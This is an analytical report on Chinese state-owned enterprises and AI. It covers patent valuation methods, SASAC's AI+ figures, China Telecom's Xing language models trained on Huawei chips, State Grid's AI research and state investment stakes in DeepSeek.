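value = (*M* × *v*) / [*N* × (1 − *π*)]

*M* is the company's market value, and *v* is the part of the share-price change that the method attributes to its new patents. *N* is the number of patents the company received that day. The last term accounts for investors' expectation that some applications would succeed, and *π* is the probability of success.

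For example, if a company worth 100 billion yuan receives 20 patents on one day, *v* is 0.02% and *π* is 0.5, the patents together raise the company's value by 20 million yuan, or 1 million yuan each. Since investors had already priced in half of each patent's value, the estimate for each patent is 2 million yuan.

Three features of the method make the results less informative than they seem:

- **Every patent has a positive value.** The method assumes that a patent can't reduce a company's value, so *v* is above zero even if the share price falls. A positive average therefore can't show that Chinese patents are worth something. Only differences between patents can be informative.
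- **Large companies have more valuable patents.** With the same *v* and *N*, a patent from a company worth 10 billion yuan would get a value of only 0.2 million yuan. Patents that one company receives on the same day all get the same value, whether they concern AI or not. If AI patents belong mostly to large companies, they will look more valuable even if investors don't care about AI.
- **Subsidies can raise share prices too.** Fang and colleagues argue that the premium is hard to reconcile with the view that companies patent only to collect subsidies. But if a patent helps a company to qualify for a lower tax rate, it raises future profits, and investors should be willing to pay for that.

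A fairly easy way to check the second problem would be to compare AI patents with other patents the same company received on different days, or at least with patents from companies of similar size. The published comparison uses simple averages.

Even if the premium is real, it doesn't show that the state sector's AI patents are valuable. Fang and colleagues say in their introduction that share prices can't directly reveal the value of patents whose owners aren't listed. Yet in their conclusion they extend the premium to patents "produced by non-market actors in China", by which they mean universities and SOEs. Stanford SCCEI repeats this claim in its summary.

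The method can't support this claim for universities, because they have no share price. It could in principle support it for SOEs, since many have listed subsidiaries, but the published figure combines all listed companies. The average could be positive because private firms' AI patents are very valuable, even if SOEs' AI patents are worth no more than their other patents.

The sample also probably leaves out the ten largest holders of Chinese AI patents. Five are universities, and Huawei and State Grid's parent company are unlisted. The other three, Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba, are listed in Hong Kong or New York. Fang and colleagues don't say which stock exchanges they cover. If they used only those in mainland China, their estimates exclude all ten, apart from any patents held by listed subsidiaries such as State Grid's NARI Technology.

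Private firms' citations are better evidence that SOEs' AI patents have some value, though they can't show how much the patents are worth.

Fang and colleagues could test their claim about SOEs with data they already have by calculating the AI premium separately for listed SOEs and listed private firms. The result might depend heavily on whether Hikvision, which is listed in Shenzhen, counts as state-owned, so they would need to report it under both classifications.

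## What do state-owned firms build in AI, and whose AI do they use?

Central SOEs build language models, data centres and industrial control systems, and much of the technology in these systems comes from private firms. China Telecom, for example, trained its newest language model on Huawei chips and took several of its main design features from DeepSeek, a private AI company. SASAC reports that the central SOEs are adopting AI quickly, but its figures mostly cover what the companies have built or collected, and it is far less certain how much they use AI.

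### SASAC's "AI+" action

The "AI+" special action is a SASAC programme that pushes central SOEs to adopt AI and to share models, data and computing power. Dai Xi, the head of SASAC's planning bureau, described its results at a press conference on 28 September 2026. These figures come from 潘 (2026), in *国务院国资委答新京报贝壳财经：推动人工智能扎根实体、普惠发展*, a report in the Beijing News:

| | SASAC's figure |
|---|---|
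| Benchmark uses of AI, in 20 sectors | 100 |
| Industry-specific models | More than 100 |
| Datasets shared through four industry groups | More than 1,000 |
| Models on a shared community site | More than 30,000 |
| Datasets on the site | 4,000 |
| Developers the site supports | More than 30,000 |

These figures all come from the government, which owns the companies, and none of them measures how often anyone uses the models or data.

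The benchmark uses are showcase examples, not a count of all the AI in central SOEs. Still, 100 is a small number for the SASAC groups. They had about 45,000 subsidiaries in total in 2019, so there is roughly one showcase for every 450 subsidiaries.

Even if all of the SOEs' industry models are on the community site, they make up less than 1% of the 30,000 models there. The rest are probably general open models, small models for single tasks and multiple versions of the same model.

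The site also offers free computing power. By July 2026 it had more than 280 partner organisations and more than 2,000 Chinese-made AI chips available for free use, according to *央企人工智能赋能实体经济进入体系化推进新阶段* (杨 and 周, 2026), a report from the state news agency Xinhua. That is useful for students and small firms, but China Telecom used four times as many chips to train a single model, and the site has only about one chip for every 15 developers.

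SASAC has put a value on at least one use, an AI controller at the steelmaker China Baowu that runs a furnace from mixing raw materials to removing slag. It brings in tens of millions of yuan a year, according to *'AI+' Initiative Powers Intelligent Transformation*, an article in the science ministry's newspaper, 科技日报. If all 100 benchmark uses earned 50 million yuan each, the total would be 5 billion yuan, or about 0.2% of central SOEs' annual profits at their 2026 rate. The gains could be much larger if Baowu and other steelmakers installed the system on every suitable furnace.

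Research spending gives some idea of the money available. Central SOEs spent 591.23 billion yuan on research and development in the first eight months of 2026, according to Xinhua's *China's central SOEs set priorities in push to sharpen core competitiveness* (2026). That was 2.7% more than a year earlier, while their assets grew 4.2%. They made profits of 1.8 trillion yuan at a margin of 7.5%, which implies revenue of about 24 trillion yuan. Research therefore took up roughly 2.5% of revenue, compared with more than a tenth at Hikvision.

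SASAC expects the companies' research spending to exceed 1 trillion yuan for the full year. To reach that, they would have to spend about 102 billion yuan a month from September to December, compared with 74 billion a month through August. That is possible if they book a lot of research costs at the end of the year. The total covers all kinds of research, from shipbuilding to nuclear power, so it is an upper limit on what they spend on AI research.

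### China Telecom's language models

SASAC names two home-grown foundation models (large general-purpose models that others can adapt), China Telecom's Xingchen and China Mobile's Jiutian. China Telecom has published technical reports on its models since January 2024, so readers can trace how the models developed and what went into them.

A language model's size is usually given in parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The first report, *TeleChat Technical Report* (2024), covers models with 3, 7 and 12 billion parameters. China Telecom released the two larger models with open weights, which anyone can download and run. They performed about as well as other open models of similar size.

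Three months later, *Tele-FLM Technical Report* (2024) compared a larger China Telecom model with those of private companies. On Chinese-language tests, the China Telecom model reached 84% of the performance of Alibaba's Qwen1.5-72B and was about level with DeepSeek's 67-billion-parameter model. Qwen1.5-72B was larger than China Telecom's model, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that China Telecom's methods were worse.

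The models then grew quickly. By December 2025 the series ranged from 105 billion to over a trillion parameters, and China Telecom had trained every model in it on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (2025), which the two companies wrote together.

The latest model, Xing4.1-Preview, has 285 billion parameters and can handle up to a million tokens (words or parts of words) at once. China Telecom released it on 23 November 2026 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use and modification, according to Radar Digital's *China Telecom trains 285B AI with Huawei chips* (2026).

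The model uses a mixture-of-experts design. Most of its layers contain 256 small networks, called experts, and for each token the model selects eight of them and adds one that it always uses. Processing a token therefore uses only about 17 billion parameters, or 6% of the total, so the model takes much less computation to run than an ordinary one of the same size.

### Fitting a model to Huawei's chips

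Most developers of open models train them on Nvidia's graphics processors, but China Telecom used 8,192 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and Huawei's MindSpore software. *TeleChat to Xing4* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains how the chips affected the design. The 910C is fast at multiplying large matrices, which is most of the work in a language model, but weaker at the smaller calculations between those multiplications and at moving data in and out of memory.

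The team therefore made the model wider and shallower. Every layer adds some of the small calculations, so having fewer layers means less of the work that the chip does badly. An earlier design had 60 layers with experts 1,536 units wide, while the final one has 45 layers with experts 2,048 units wide. The total width is the same in both:

60 × 1,536 = 45 × 2,048 = 92,160

The number of parameters hardly changes, but training runs about 10% faster.

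Splitting the work among thousands of chips was another problem. In the usual method, pipeline parallelism, each group of chips holds a few of the model's layers, and batches of text pass from one group to the next. The last group has nothing to do until the first batch arrives, and the first group has nothing to do while the last batch finishes. With *p* groups and *m* batches, the share of time lost is:

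(*p* − 1) / (*m* + *p* − 1)

With four groups and eight batches, that is 3/11, or about 27%.

China Telecom's engineers avoided this by storing a slice of the model's parameters on each chip. Shortly before a layer runs, the chips collect the missing slices from their neighbours. Huawei groups the chips into "SuperPoDs" with very fast internal connections, so most of this traffic stays inside a SuperPoD. Hu and colleagues tested the method on 1,024 chips with very long texts, then added further improvements:

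| Method | Time per training step |
|---|---|
| Pipeline parallelism | 36.4 seconds |
| Slices shared within each SuperPoD | 31.8 seconds |
| Also letting one chip calculate each matrix update, instead of several repeating it | 28.9 seconds |
| Also processing some of the attention system's updates earlier | 24.5 seconds |

The last figure is about a third lower than the first, but the gains are smaller with shorter texts. The team reports that training sped up by 15% to 30% overall, according to *8192张昇腾训出285B大模型！权重开源，32页训练手册全公开* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology site QbitAI (量子位).

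QbitAI also reports the team's claim that it raised the 910C's training efficiency from 60% to 93% of that of Nvidia chips with the same computing power. These figures aren't independent, because they come from a live broadcast that QbitAI helped to host. They also compare equal amounts of computing power, not single chips, so a cluster could score 93% even if it needed more chips and more electricity to supply the same computing power.

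In a simulation, the model's attention system, which decides which earlier parts of a text to consult, lets it read long prompts 2.67 times as fast as a simpler design. QbitAI gives the widely repeated figure of 4.68 times, but that simulated result includes the gain from IndexShare, a feature that Hu and colleagues say the current preview doesn't use yet.

China Telecom is now training a model with a trillion parameters, and some problems appear only at that scale. At one point, the larger model predicted text better than the 285-billion-parameter one but did worse in tests. The team traced this to small differences between how the software calculated results during training and during use. The team had tolerated errors of that size in the smaller model.

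### How good is the result?

SuperCLUE, a Chinese testing organisation, ranked Xing4.1-Preview third in two tests in November 2026. One covers coding and the other covers agents, meaning models that use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps. These are the scores that 云鹏 (2026), in *国芯训国模，真交卷了*, gives in a review for a Chinese technology site:

| Test | Model | Developer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
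| Agents | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | DeepSeek | 96.6 |
| Agents | GLM-5.3-Flash | Z.ai | 96.6 |
| Agents | Xing4.1-Preview | China Telecom | 96.2 |
| Agents | Hy3 | Tencent | 96.2 |
| Coding | Xing4.1-Preview | China Telecom | 73.3 |
| Coding | DeepSeek-V4-Flash (July version) | DeepSeek | About 63 |

Radar Digital reports that each ranking had only six models, which makes third place less impressive. The top four scores in the agent test are so close that they barely separate the models. In coding, China Telecom's model leads the fourth-placed DeepSeek model by ten points, but DeepSeek has since replaced that version. Several of the rivals are also "Flash" models, a name developers usually give to their faster, cheaper versions. Most of the other published results come from China Telecom's own evaluations.

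China Telecom's Xing4.1-Preview scores within half a point of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in the agent test with only about half as many parameters. DeepSeek's model has 552 billion, according to Franzen (2026), who covered its launch for the technology site VentureBeat.

So an SOE can now use Chinese chips to train a model that competes with some of the private companies' cheaper ones. It is unknown whether an SOE can match their best models, and six-model rankings are not enough to tell.

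### Whose ideas are in the model?

China Telecom calls Xing4.1-Preview independently developed from data to deployment, in the launch announcement that DoNews' *星辰大模型Xing4.1-Preview正式发布 以技术创新推动国产AI普惠应用* carried on 4 December 2026. This is fair as a description of who did the training, but the technical report credits many of the main design ideas to private Chinese companies:

| Part of the Xing 4 series | What it does | Company behind it |
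|---|---|---|
| Multi-head latent attention | Compresses the model's stored record of earlier text | DeepSeek |
| Sparse attention | Selects the earlier tokens worth consulting | DeepSeek |
| Hyper-connections (29-billion-parameter model) | Control how information passes between layers | DeepSeek |
| IndexShare (planned) | Reuses one layer's selection of tokens in other layers | Z.ai |
| Muon, in its large-scale form | Adjusts the parameters during training | Moonshot |
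| Ascend 910C and MindSpore | Chips and training software | Huawei |

Borrowing of this kind is normal. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot publish their methods, and each builds on the others' work as well as on American research. China Telecom has started publishing its methods too. Its trillion-parameter models use a modified form of DeepSeek's hyper-connections, and several Xing 4 engineers described the change in a paper. Its methods for training on Ascend chips are also public, so a private company could adopt them.

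Some of the software is foreign. To train the model as an agent, China Telecom built a system called TeleGym, where the model practises tasks such as fixing a program. TeleGym accepts several agent programs, including Claude Code from the American company Anthropic. An agent program handles files and commands, while a language model makes the decisions. In TeleGym that model is China Telecom's own, not Anthropic's Claude.

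China Telecom, an SOE, led the team behind Xing 4, which also included Huawei, a private firm, and the Harbin Institute of Technology's Shenzhen campus. Huawei's role goes back at least to the previous generation of models. In *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025), China Telecom's researchers thank two Huawei teams for helping to develop and optimise the models on Ascend chips. It is hard to say how much of the skill needed to train on 8,192 chips belongs to China Telecom and how much to Huawei.

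SOEs cite private firms' AI patents less readily than those of other SOEs. But patent citations would miss most of what China Telecom learned from private firms, because it learned from DeepSeek through papers and from Huawei by working with its engineers, and neither kind of learning needs to appear in a patent. One model isn't enough to tell how typical this is of SOEs, but it suggests that citations understate how much the builders of large language models take from private firms.

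### Who owns the computing power?

The state telecom operators own many of China's data centres, so they have an important role in AI even when customers prefer another company's model. Michael Wade of IMD, a Swiss business school, says in Xinhua's *China leads world in GenAI patents from 2014 to 2023* (2025) that China Mobile is investing billions of dollars in AI data centres. SASAC has pressed the operators to build faster.

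An operator can make money from a data centre in several ways. It can use the chips itself, as China Telecom did when it trained Xing 4 on 8,192 chips from one of its production clusters. It can rent chips by the hour to a company that wants to train or run its own model. Or it can run a model for customers and charge for each token, so that customers don't need to know anything about the hardware.

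Scheduling platforms, such as China Telecom's Xirang and China Mobile's Computing Network Brain, connect the data centres. When a customer submits a job, the platform looks for a data centre with suitable chips to spare, ideally where electricity is cheap. SASAC says that coordinating computing with the power supply has cut the operators' electricity costs by up to 30%, though the average saving may be much smaller.

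Central SOEs planned to invest about 2 trillion yuan in 2026 in what the government calls the "six networks": water, electricity, computing, communications, underground pipes and logistics. Computing's share could be anything from a small fraction of that to several hundred billion yuan.

SOEs have both political and practical reasons to prefer Chinese chips. The free chips on SASAC's community site are all Chinese, and China Telecom presents its all-Chinese hardware and software as a main selling point. American restrictions also encourage this preference. On 19 November 2026, four days before the release of Xing4.1-Preview, the US government published rules that limit some Chinese companies' remote use of advanced American chips in other countries. A company that has learned to train on Ascend has less to lose from such rules.

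The switch to Chinese chips is hard to measure. The research firm IDC, cited by QbitAI, counted 2.008 million AI chips shipped to Chinese data centres in the first half of 2026. Slightly more than half, 1.016 million, were specialised AI processors like Ascend, and the rest were graphics processors, the type that Nvidia makes. This was the first half-year in which specialised chips outnumbered graphics processors, and their shipments had grown by almost 80% in a year. But these categories don't show where a chip comes from. Several Chinese companies make graphics processors, so the Chinese share could well be higher than half.

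Choosing Chinese chips means extra engineering work. China Telecom's engineers said in their broadcast that nearly all academic experience is with Nvidia's software, so they had to reproduce each step themselves when moving to a Chinese system. A private start-up with less money might not be able to afford that. If the operators solve these problems and publish the solutions, smaller companies benefit too, which is probably the best economic argument for giving SOEs this job.

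### How private models reach state firms

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that could work through difficult problems step by step. Within weeks, all three state telecom operators were offering DeepSeek's models through their cloud services. China Telecom and China Mobile already had their own models, but their customers wanted DeepSeek's.

Open weights suit SOEs for several reasons. An oil company can install an open-weight model on its own servers, so its geological data stay inside the company. It can train the model further on its own manuals and records. It doesn't need a contract with the developer, and it keeps its copy if the developer withdraws the model. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash comes with the MIT licence, which permits all of this, including commercial use.

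The main obstacle is hardware. If each parameter takes up one byte, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash needs 552 gigabytes of memory for its parameters alone, and Xing4.1-Preview needs 285. Either would have to run on several chips. China Telecom's smaller open model, Xing4.0-29B-A4B, needs only 29 gigabytes and could fit on one. A power station might install a model of that size, while a head office would probably rent access to a larger one from an operator.

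The operators therefore both distribute private companies' AI and compete with it. When a customer runs DeepSeek's model in China Telecom's data centre, China Telecom collects the fee, and the model's licence doesn't entitle DeepSeek to a share. DeepSeek earns money when customers use its own service, which is cheap, at $0.15 per million tokens of new input and $0.60 per million tokens of output outside peak hours.

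Low prices make it hard for SOEs to sell their own models. China Telecom is offering new users of Xing4.1-Preview a billion free tokens until 15 December 2026. At DeepSeek's off-peak prices, a billion tokens would cost $150 if they were all new input and $600 if they were all output, so the offer is generous for a student but would save a company little money.

Purchasing rules favour Chinese suppliers, whether state-owned or private. In 2022 SASAC told central SOEs to replace foreign software by 2027, according to press reports on a directive known as Document 79. A rule against foreign products gives SOEs no reason to choose a model from state-owned China Telecom over one from a private Chinese firm such as DeepSeek or Alibaba.

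It is unclear from SASAC's account how many of the SOEs' industry models are built on private models. Dai Xi credited Xingchen and Jiutian with helping to bring about more than 100 of the industry models. That could mean that SOEs adapted those two models, or only that they followed the operators' example and adapted DeepSeek or Qwen. If most of the 100 are built on private models, the SOEs' contribution is mainly data and knowledge of their industries, while private firms supply the general-purpose AI.

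### What does State Grid use AI for?

State Grid, the SOE with the most AI patents, has to balance electricity supply and demand at every moment and keep voltages within safe limits. Its AI patents reflect this work and are strongest in planning and control.

Voltage control shows what such work involves. The voltage on a local power line changes along its length, by roughly:

voltage drop = (*R* × *P* + *X* × *Q*) / *V*

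*P* is the power that customers at the far end draw, and *Q* is reactive power, which motors and similar equipment exchange with the grid without using it up. *R* and *X* describe the line's resistance to each, and *V* is the voltage. Grid operators can switch on a capacitor near the customers to supply the reactive power.

Suppose a 10,000-volt line has an *R* and *X* of 2 ohms each. In the evening, customers draw 2 megawatts and 1 megavar of reactive power. At midday, their solar panels produce 4 megawatts, so 2 megawatts flow back up the line.

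| Time | Capacitor | Voltage at the far end |
|---|---|---|
| Evening | Off | 6% lower |
| Evening | On | 4% lower |
| Midday | Off | 2% higher |
| Midday | On | 4% higher |

The capacitor helps in the evening but does harm at midday, so someone has to switch it on and off at the right times, on thousands of lines, as clouds and demand change.

Computer programs can calculate the best settings, but they need detailed, up-to-date data, which local networks often lack. Human operators manage by combining rules, past cases and experience. *Large Language Model as An Operator* (2025) proposes giving a language model the same materials and letting it learn from experience. State Grid funded the research, and its Beijing subsidiary worked on it with a state laboratory for power systems. Here the state sector is using language models for a problem that few private AI companies would have chosen,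 because they don't run a grid.

However, a research paper doesn't prove that a language model controls any part of State Grid's network. A wrong command could damage equipment or black out a neighbourhood, so any sensible operator would test each suggestion in a simulation and probably have a person approve it. Older methods, such as forecasting demand from weather data, are much less risky and more likely to be in everyday use.

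The grid example also shows why general rankings of language models are a poor guide to SOEs' AI. These rankings don't cover forecasting programs, yet one that prevents a few power cuts may be worth more to State Grid than a chatbot better than DeepSeek's.

### How deep does the use go?

IMD's AI Maturity Index rates state-owned firms less favorably than SASAC does. It ranks 300 of the world's largest companies on how well they have used AI to change their strategy and operations. In November 2025, Wade said that technology companies and insurers were the most advanced Chinese firms in the index, and that "traditional state-owned enterprises (SOEs) in energy and construction rank lowest."

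The index is useful evidence because IMD has no stake in the AI+ action, but it reflects companies' industries at least as much as their ownership. Insurance is one of the industries that scored best, and some of China's largest insurers are state-owned too. Handling claims and setting prices is mostly work with documents and data, which suits AI better than pouring concrete does. Separating out the effect of ownership would require comparing state-owned builders with private builders, or Chinese oil companies with foreign ones.

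The index also misses some of the most important SOEs. It draws its companies from a *Forbes* list of publicly traded firms, so State Grid's parent company can't appear. It also gives weight to leadership, culture and ethics as well as technology, so a utility with excellent forecasting software but old-fashioned management could score badly.

IMD reports that revenue grew by an average of 6.79% at the companies most advanced in AI and shrank by 0.51% at the least advanced. This doesn't show that SOEs are losing money by neglecting AI, because technology companies have been growing quickly for other reasons and an oil company's revenue depends mainly on the price of oil.

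SASAC's statements suggest that AI use was still patchy in 2026. In July it started a joint project in which 13 central SOEs will develop AI tools for writing software. It described the project as a move from "scattered" pilots to a shared effort, which implies that most earlier work had been pilots. Even Xing4.1-Preview is still in an internal trial at China Telecom. The company calls the trial large-scale, but that could mean anything from a few departments to most of its staff.

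At a meeting on 20 September 2026, SASAC's leaders called on central SOEs to speed up their use of AI in manufacturing, from research to management. They promised funding and changes to how SASAC assesses companies, according to the business news outlet Yicai (第一财经, *国务院国资委：推动中央企业加速人工智能在制造业各领域普及应用*, 2026). The new assessments could speed adoption, because managers who hope for promotion pay attention to what SASAC measures.

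It could also repeat the mistakes of the patent targets. If SASAC rewards companies for how many models they have, a steelworks could download an open-weight model, train it on a few manuals and report it as an industry model, even if nobody at the plant ever used it. Measures such as energy used per tonne of steel, or minutes per year that customers spend without power, would be much harder to manipulate.

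## What changes when the state owns part of a private AI firm?

State ownership often changes very little inside the firm, because a state shareholder's power depends more on the terms of its shares than on how many it holds. China Mobile and China Telecom both bought stakes in DeepSeek in 2026 but got no voting rights. Yet a government fund that holds 1% of an internet company's subsidiary may be able to block the appointment of its executives. State money has probably changed venture capital more than it has changed firms like DeepSeek.

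### What the state gets for its money

An ordinary share entitles its owner to part of the profits and a vote at shareholder meetings. Investors can accept fewer rights than these or bargain for more, such as a board seat or a veto over certain decisions. In China they commonly ask for a buy-back clause, which obliges the company or its founder to repurchase the shares, usually with interest, if the company hasn't listed on a stock exchange by an agreed date. The Chinese state invests in AI firms through four main channels, and its rights differ a lot between them.

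Government guidance funds, which use public money to steer capital into favoured industries, are the most common channel. Beraja, Peng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* that most are limited partnerships, in which a general partner makes the decisions and limited partners supply money and share the profits. The general partner is usually a government agency, and the limited partners are often SOEs and state banks. Many funds have to invest locally, in particular industries, or at particular stages of a company's growth.

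The agency can veto the fund's investments, but this power doesn't extend to what a company does afterwards. In most cases the government isn't a direct shareholder. About 73% of guidance fund money goes into other funds first, and the manager of the last fund in the chain is the one who deals with the company.

The National AI Industry Investment Fund is a central government fund set up in January 2025 with about 60 billion yuan, nearly all of it from the third phase of the Big Fund, the state's semiconductor fund. It can buy shares directly, as it did in DeepSeek, where it reportedly received voting rights that other outside investors did not.

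SOEs and cities also buy stakes, often alongside a business deal. China Mobile's 2012 deal to invest in iFlytek, for example, included an agreement to cooperate on voice technology and customer service. According to Cheng and Lim, China Mobile also got a seat on the board and another on the supervisory board, and iFlytek created a strategy committee, with at least one China Mobile nominee, to advise on major investments and research priorities. In return, China Mobile promised not to increase its stake without the consent of iFlytek's controlling shareholders.

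The insurer Ping An has a similar arrangement with the city of Shenzhen, whose investment company owns 5.29% of it. The investment company's chairman, who is also its Communist Party secretary, sits on Ping An's board and its strategy and investment committee. Ping An reports that it adopted all of the committee members' opinions and suggestions. Cheng and Lim take this as a sign of the committee's influence, but Ping An could report the same if the committee never suggested anything its managers disliked.

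The last channel is the special management share, or "golden share". The Communist Party proposed these shares in 2013 for state media companies that were being restructured, and the government later extended them to private internet and AI companies. A golden share is often only 1% of the equity, but it often includes access to the board. It can also carry a veto over executive appointments and the direction of investment, which lets its holder block these decisions even if all the other shareholders support them.

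A fund controlled by the Cyberspace Administration of China holds small stakes in subsidiaries of Tencent and Alibaba. The Cyberspace Administration is also the internet regulator, so it could pressure both companies before it owned any shares. That makes it hard to tell how much power the shares add.

| Channel | Typical or known stake | Votes and board seats | Special rights or limits |
|---|---|---|---|
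| Guidance fund, through other funds | Varies | Usually none of its own | Veto over the guidance fund's own investments |
| National AI fund in DeepSeek | Under 1% | Votes, no reported board seat | Possibly free to sell early |
| China Mobile in iFlytek | 15% at first | Votes, board and committee seats | Can't raise its stake without consent |
| China Mobile in DeepSeek | About 1.3% | None | Can't sell for years |
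| Golden share | About 1% | Often board access | Veto over some major decisions |

### DeepSeek's first outside investors

DeepSeek took no outside money for its first three years because the hedge fund run by its founder, Liang Wenfeng, covered its costs. 虎嗅网's *DeepSeek融资1000亿，距离上市更近一步* (2026) explains why that changed. Larger companies were hiring away its researchers, and ten of the nearly 300 people credited on its V4 technical report had left by the time the report came out in April. DeepSeek could offer employees share options, but these had no market price until someone outside the company bought shares. It also wanted money to build its own data centres.

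DeepSeek's first funding round closed in June 2026 at about 51 billion yuan. Liang supplied about 20 billion, Tencent 10 billion and the battery maker CATL 5 billion. The Big Fund did not lead the round, despite speculation that it would, according to *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026). The national AI fund put in about 1 billion yuan, or 2% of the total.

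The terms were unusually favourable to Liang. *DeepSeek完成500亿元创纪录融资，交易架构设计特殊* (陈, 2026), citing the American news site The Information, reports that outside investors had to put their money into a limited partnership that Liang managed, instead of buying shares in DeepSeek. They got financial information and priority in future rounds, but no votes, and they couldn't sell for five years. Liang's team also checked the identity of the people and companies behind each investment fund.

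Only the national AI fund bought its shares directly and got voting rights. 陈 reports that it was also exempt from the five-year lock-up, but 杨 (2026), in *消息称DeepSeek已完成其首轮外部融资，筹集超500亿元*, says that the lock-up covered all investors. Both articles appear to relay the same report, and DeepSeek hasn't published the terms, so the exemption is uncertain.

The fund's stake gives it little voting power. Reported valuations of DeepSeek after the first round range from about 330 billion to 400 billion yuan, so 1 billion yuan bought at most 0.3% of the company. The fund can attend shareholder meetings and record objections, but it can't outvote Liang. He reportedly still holds more than 75% after the second round, which exceeds the two-thirds Chinese law requires to change a company's articles.

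### The second round

In October 2026 DeepSeek raised another 105.5 billion yuan at a valuation of 615.5 billion yuan. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* reports that the investors included some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions. *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (毕, 2026) reports that state investors supplied 27% of the money, up from 2% in June.

DeepSeek hasn't confirmed the amounts, but China's business registry shows who invested. A partnership called Hangzhou Chengyan, which has 31 outside partners, now owns 17.265% of DeepSeek (郭, 2026, *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*). The outside partners have no votes in DeepSeek either. Liang owns 99% of the partnership's manager, Hangzhou Chengce, which supplied just 0.0001% of the partnership's capital. Chengce also manages the partnership from the first round (刘, 2026, *DeepSeek千亿融资落地*).

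杨 (2026), in *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地*, lists each partner's share. Tencent reportedly paid 10 billion yuan for 9.5653% of the partnership, so the whole partnership should have cost about 104.5 billion. The same price gives an estimate for each of the investors linked to the state:

| Investor | Share of the partnership | Estimated investment | Estimated stake in DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| China Mobile | 7.65% | 8.0 billion yuan | 1.3% |
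| CITIC Securities | 7.65% | 8.0 billion yuan | 1.3% |
| Fund linked to China Life | 4.78% | 5.0 billion yuan | 0.8% |
| China Telecom | 2.87% | 3.0 billion yuan | 0.5% |
| CICC, an investment bank (two entities) | 1.91% | 2.0 billion yuan | 0.3% |
| Fund linked to SMIC, a chipmaker | 1.60% | 1.7 billion yuan | 0.3% |
| Total | 26.5% | 27.7 billion yuan | 4.6% |

The national AI fund isn't among the 31 partners, although it reportedly invested another 1 billion yuan. It almost certainly bought shares directly again. The partnership accounts for 104.5 billion of the 105.5 billion yuan, which leaves 1 billion. DeepSeek's registered capital also grew by slightly more than the partnership's share accounts for, a difference of about 0.15% of the company. At the reported valuation, 1 billion yuan would buy 0.16%.

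Adding that 1 billion brings the state's contribution to 28.7 billion yuan, or 27% of the round, which matches the reported figure. The state therefore owns about 5% of DeepSeek but has voting rights on only about 0.4%, assuming the national AI fund's new shares carry votes like its old ones. Its economic stake could be somewhat larger, because the private funds in the partnership may have state investors of their own.

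State investors had little bargaining power. One stayed out of the second round because its rules barred it from investing through this kind of structure. Investors who asked for better terms generally heard that there was no room to negotiate. Before the first round, a state-backed fund that wanted to invest 3 billion yuan got only a company email address and never heard back.

China Mobile's two investments show that a state investor's influence depends heavily on the company's bargaining power. iFlytek gave China Mobile board and committee seats when iFlytek was much smaller and China Mobile was a potential major customer. China Mobile invested about 8 billion yuan in DeepSeek and got no say in the company. Most AI start-ups probably have less bargaining power than DeepSeek, so its terms are a poor guide to what state investors usually get.

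DeepSeek also plans to list on Shanghai's STAR Market in 2027. The exchange and the securities regulator have to approve the listing, which would give the state a different kind of hold over the company. If DeepSeek applies by the end of 2026, 虎嗅网 expects that second-round investors could sell from 2029 and first-round investors from 2031.

### Influence or control?

Cheng and Lim argue that the state's minority stakes let it influence strategy while managers stay in charge of the business. They find that the state's stake in the 15 AI National Champions averages 6.17%.

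That average doesn't describe a typical champion well. Ten of the 15 have no state equity in the paper's table, and Hikvision's 41.6% accounts for almost half of the total. Without Hikvision, the average is 3.6%. The paper is also inconsistent about the most important cases. The text says the state owns shares in only three champions, but the table lists five, including the image-recognition company Yitu at 23.72%. A footnote says state-backed shareholders control iFlytek and Ping An, while the main text treats both as examples of non-controlling stakes.

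The table also omits golden shares. It covers parent companies, so it lists Tencent and Alibaba's cloud business with zero state equity, even though the internet regulator's fund owns shares in subsidiaries of both groups. Cheng and Lim discuss these shares elsewhere in the paper, but a reader who saw only the table would conclude that the state had no shareholder rights in either group.

Still, their main point holds up. None of the champions in the table has a state majority. Cheng and Lim expect the state to gain influence through board seats and similar rights, but China Mobile and China Telecom invested in DeepSeek without getting any, so they have even less power than the model predicts.

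It is less clear that board seats change what companies do. Cheng and Lim write that state directors can affect research spending, expansion and the handling of data, but they give no example of a company changing a decision because of one. China Mobile could advise iFlytek through iFlytek's strategy committee, but this does not show that iFlytek would have acted differently without the advice. Cheng and Lim set out to describe how the relationships work, not to measure the results.

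The state can influence a company without owning shares in it. The founders of Tencent, Baidu and JD.com have held positions in national political bodies, and one study found that only five of the founders or controllers of China's 100 largest private companies had no formal ties to the party-state. If nearly every large private company has such ties, it is hard to tell how much of a company's cooperation with the government is due to a state shareholding.

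Other observers think the state is using shareholdings to extend its control. State money rose from 2% to 27% of DeepSeek's funding, which seems to support this view, but the state has hardly any more votes than before. At iFlytek, by contrast, China Mobile's stake fell from 15% to about 12% by 2021. Golden shares are much better evidence of growing control, because they give a government body a legal right to block decisions that all the other shareholders support.

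Records of how state directors vote, and of when golden shareholders use their vetoes, would help settle the question, but companies don't usually publish them. Even complete records could understate the state's influence, because managers may not propose plans they expect the state to veto.

### Is state money too cautious?

Another criticism is that state investors distort venture capital by avoiding risk, since venture capital depends on accepting that many investments will fail. An official who loses public money on a failed start-up may have to explain the loss, but gets little reward if the start-up becomes another DeepSeek. Buy-back clauses add to the problem because a founder who has to repay investors after a failure has in effect taken out a loan, and may choose a safer project or not start a company at all.

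If this criticism is right, it applies to a large part of the market. State-affiliated investors supplied more than 90% of the capital committed to Chinese private equity, including venture capital, in 2025, up from just under 79% in 2021. *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026) reports these figures from the data provider Zerone.

These shares don't show how much the state's spending has grown. If the state had committed the same amount in both years, a 58% cut in other investors' commitments would still have raised its share from 79% to 90%. Chen describes the state expanding its investment while Western venture capital firms and private Chinese investors pull back. State money may be replacing investors who would have left anyway, in which case removing it would leave start-ups with even less funding.

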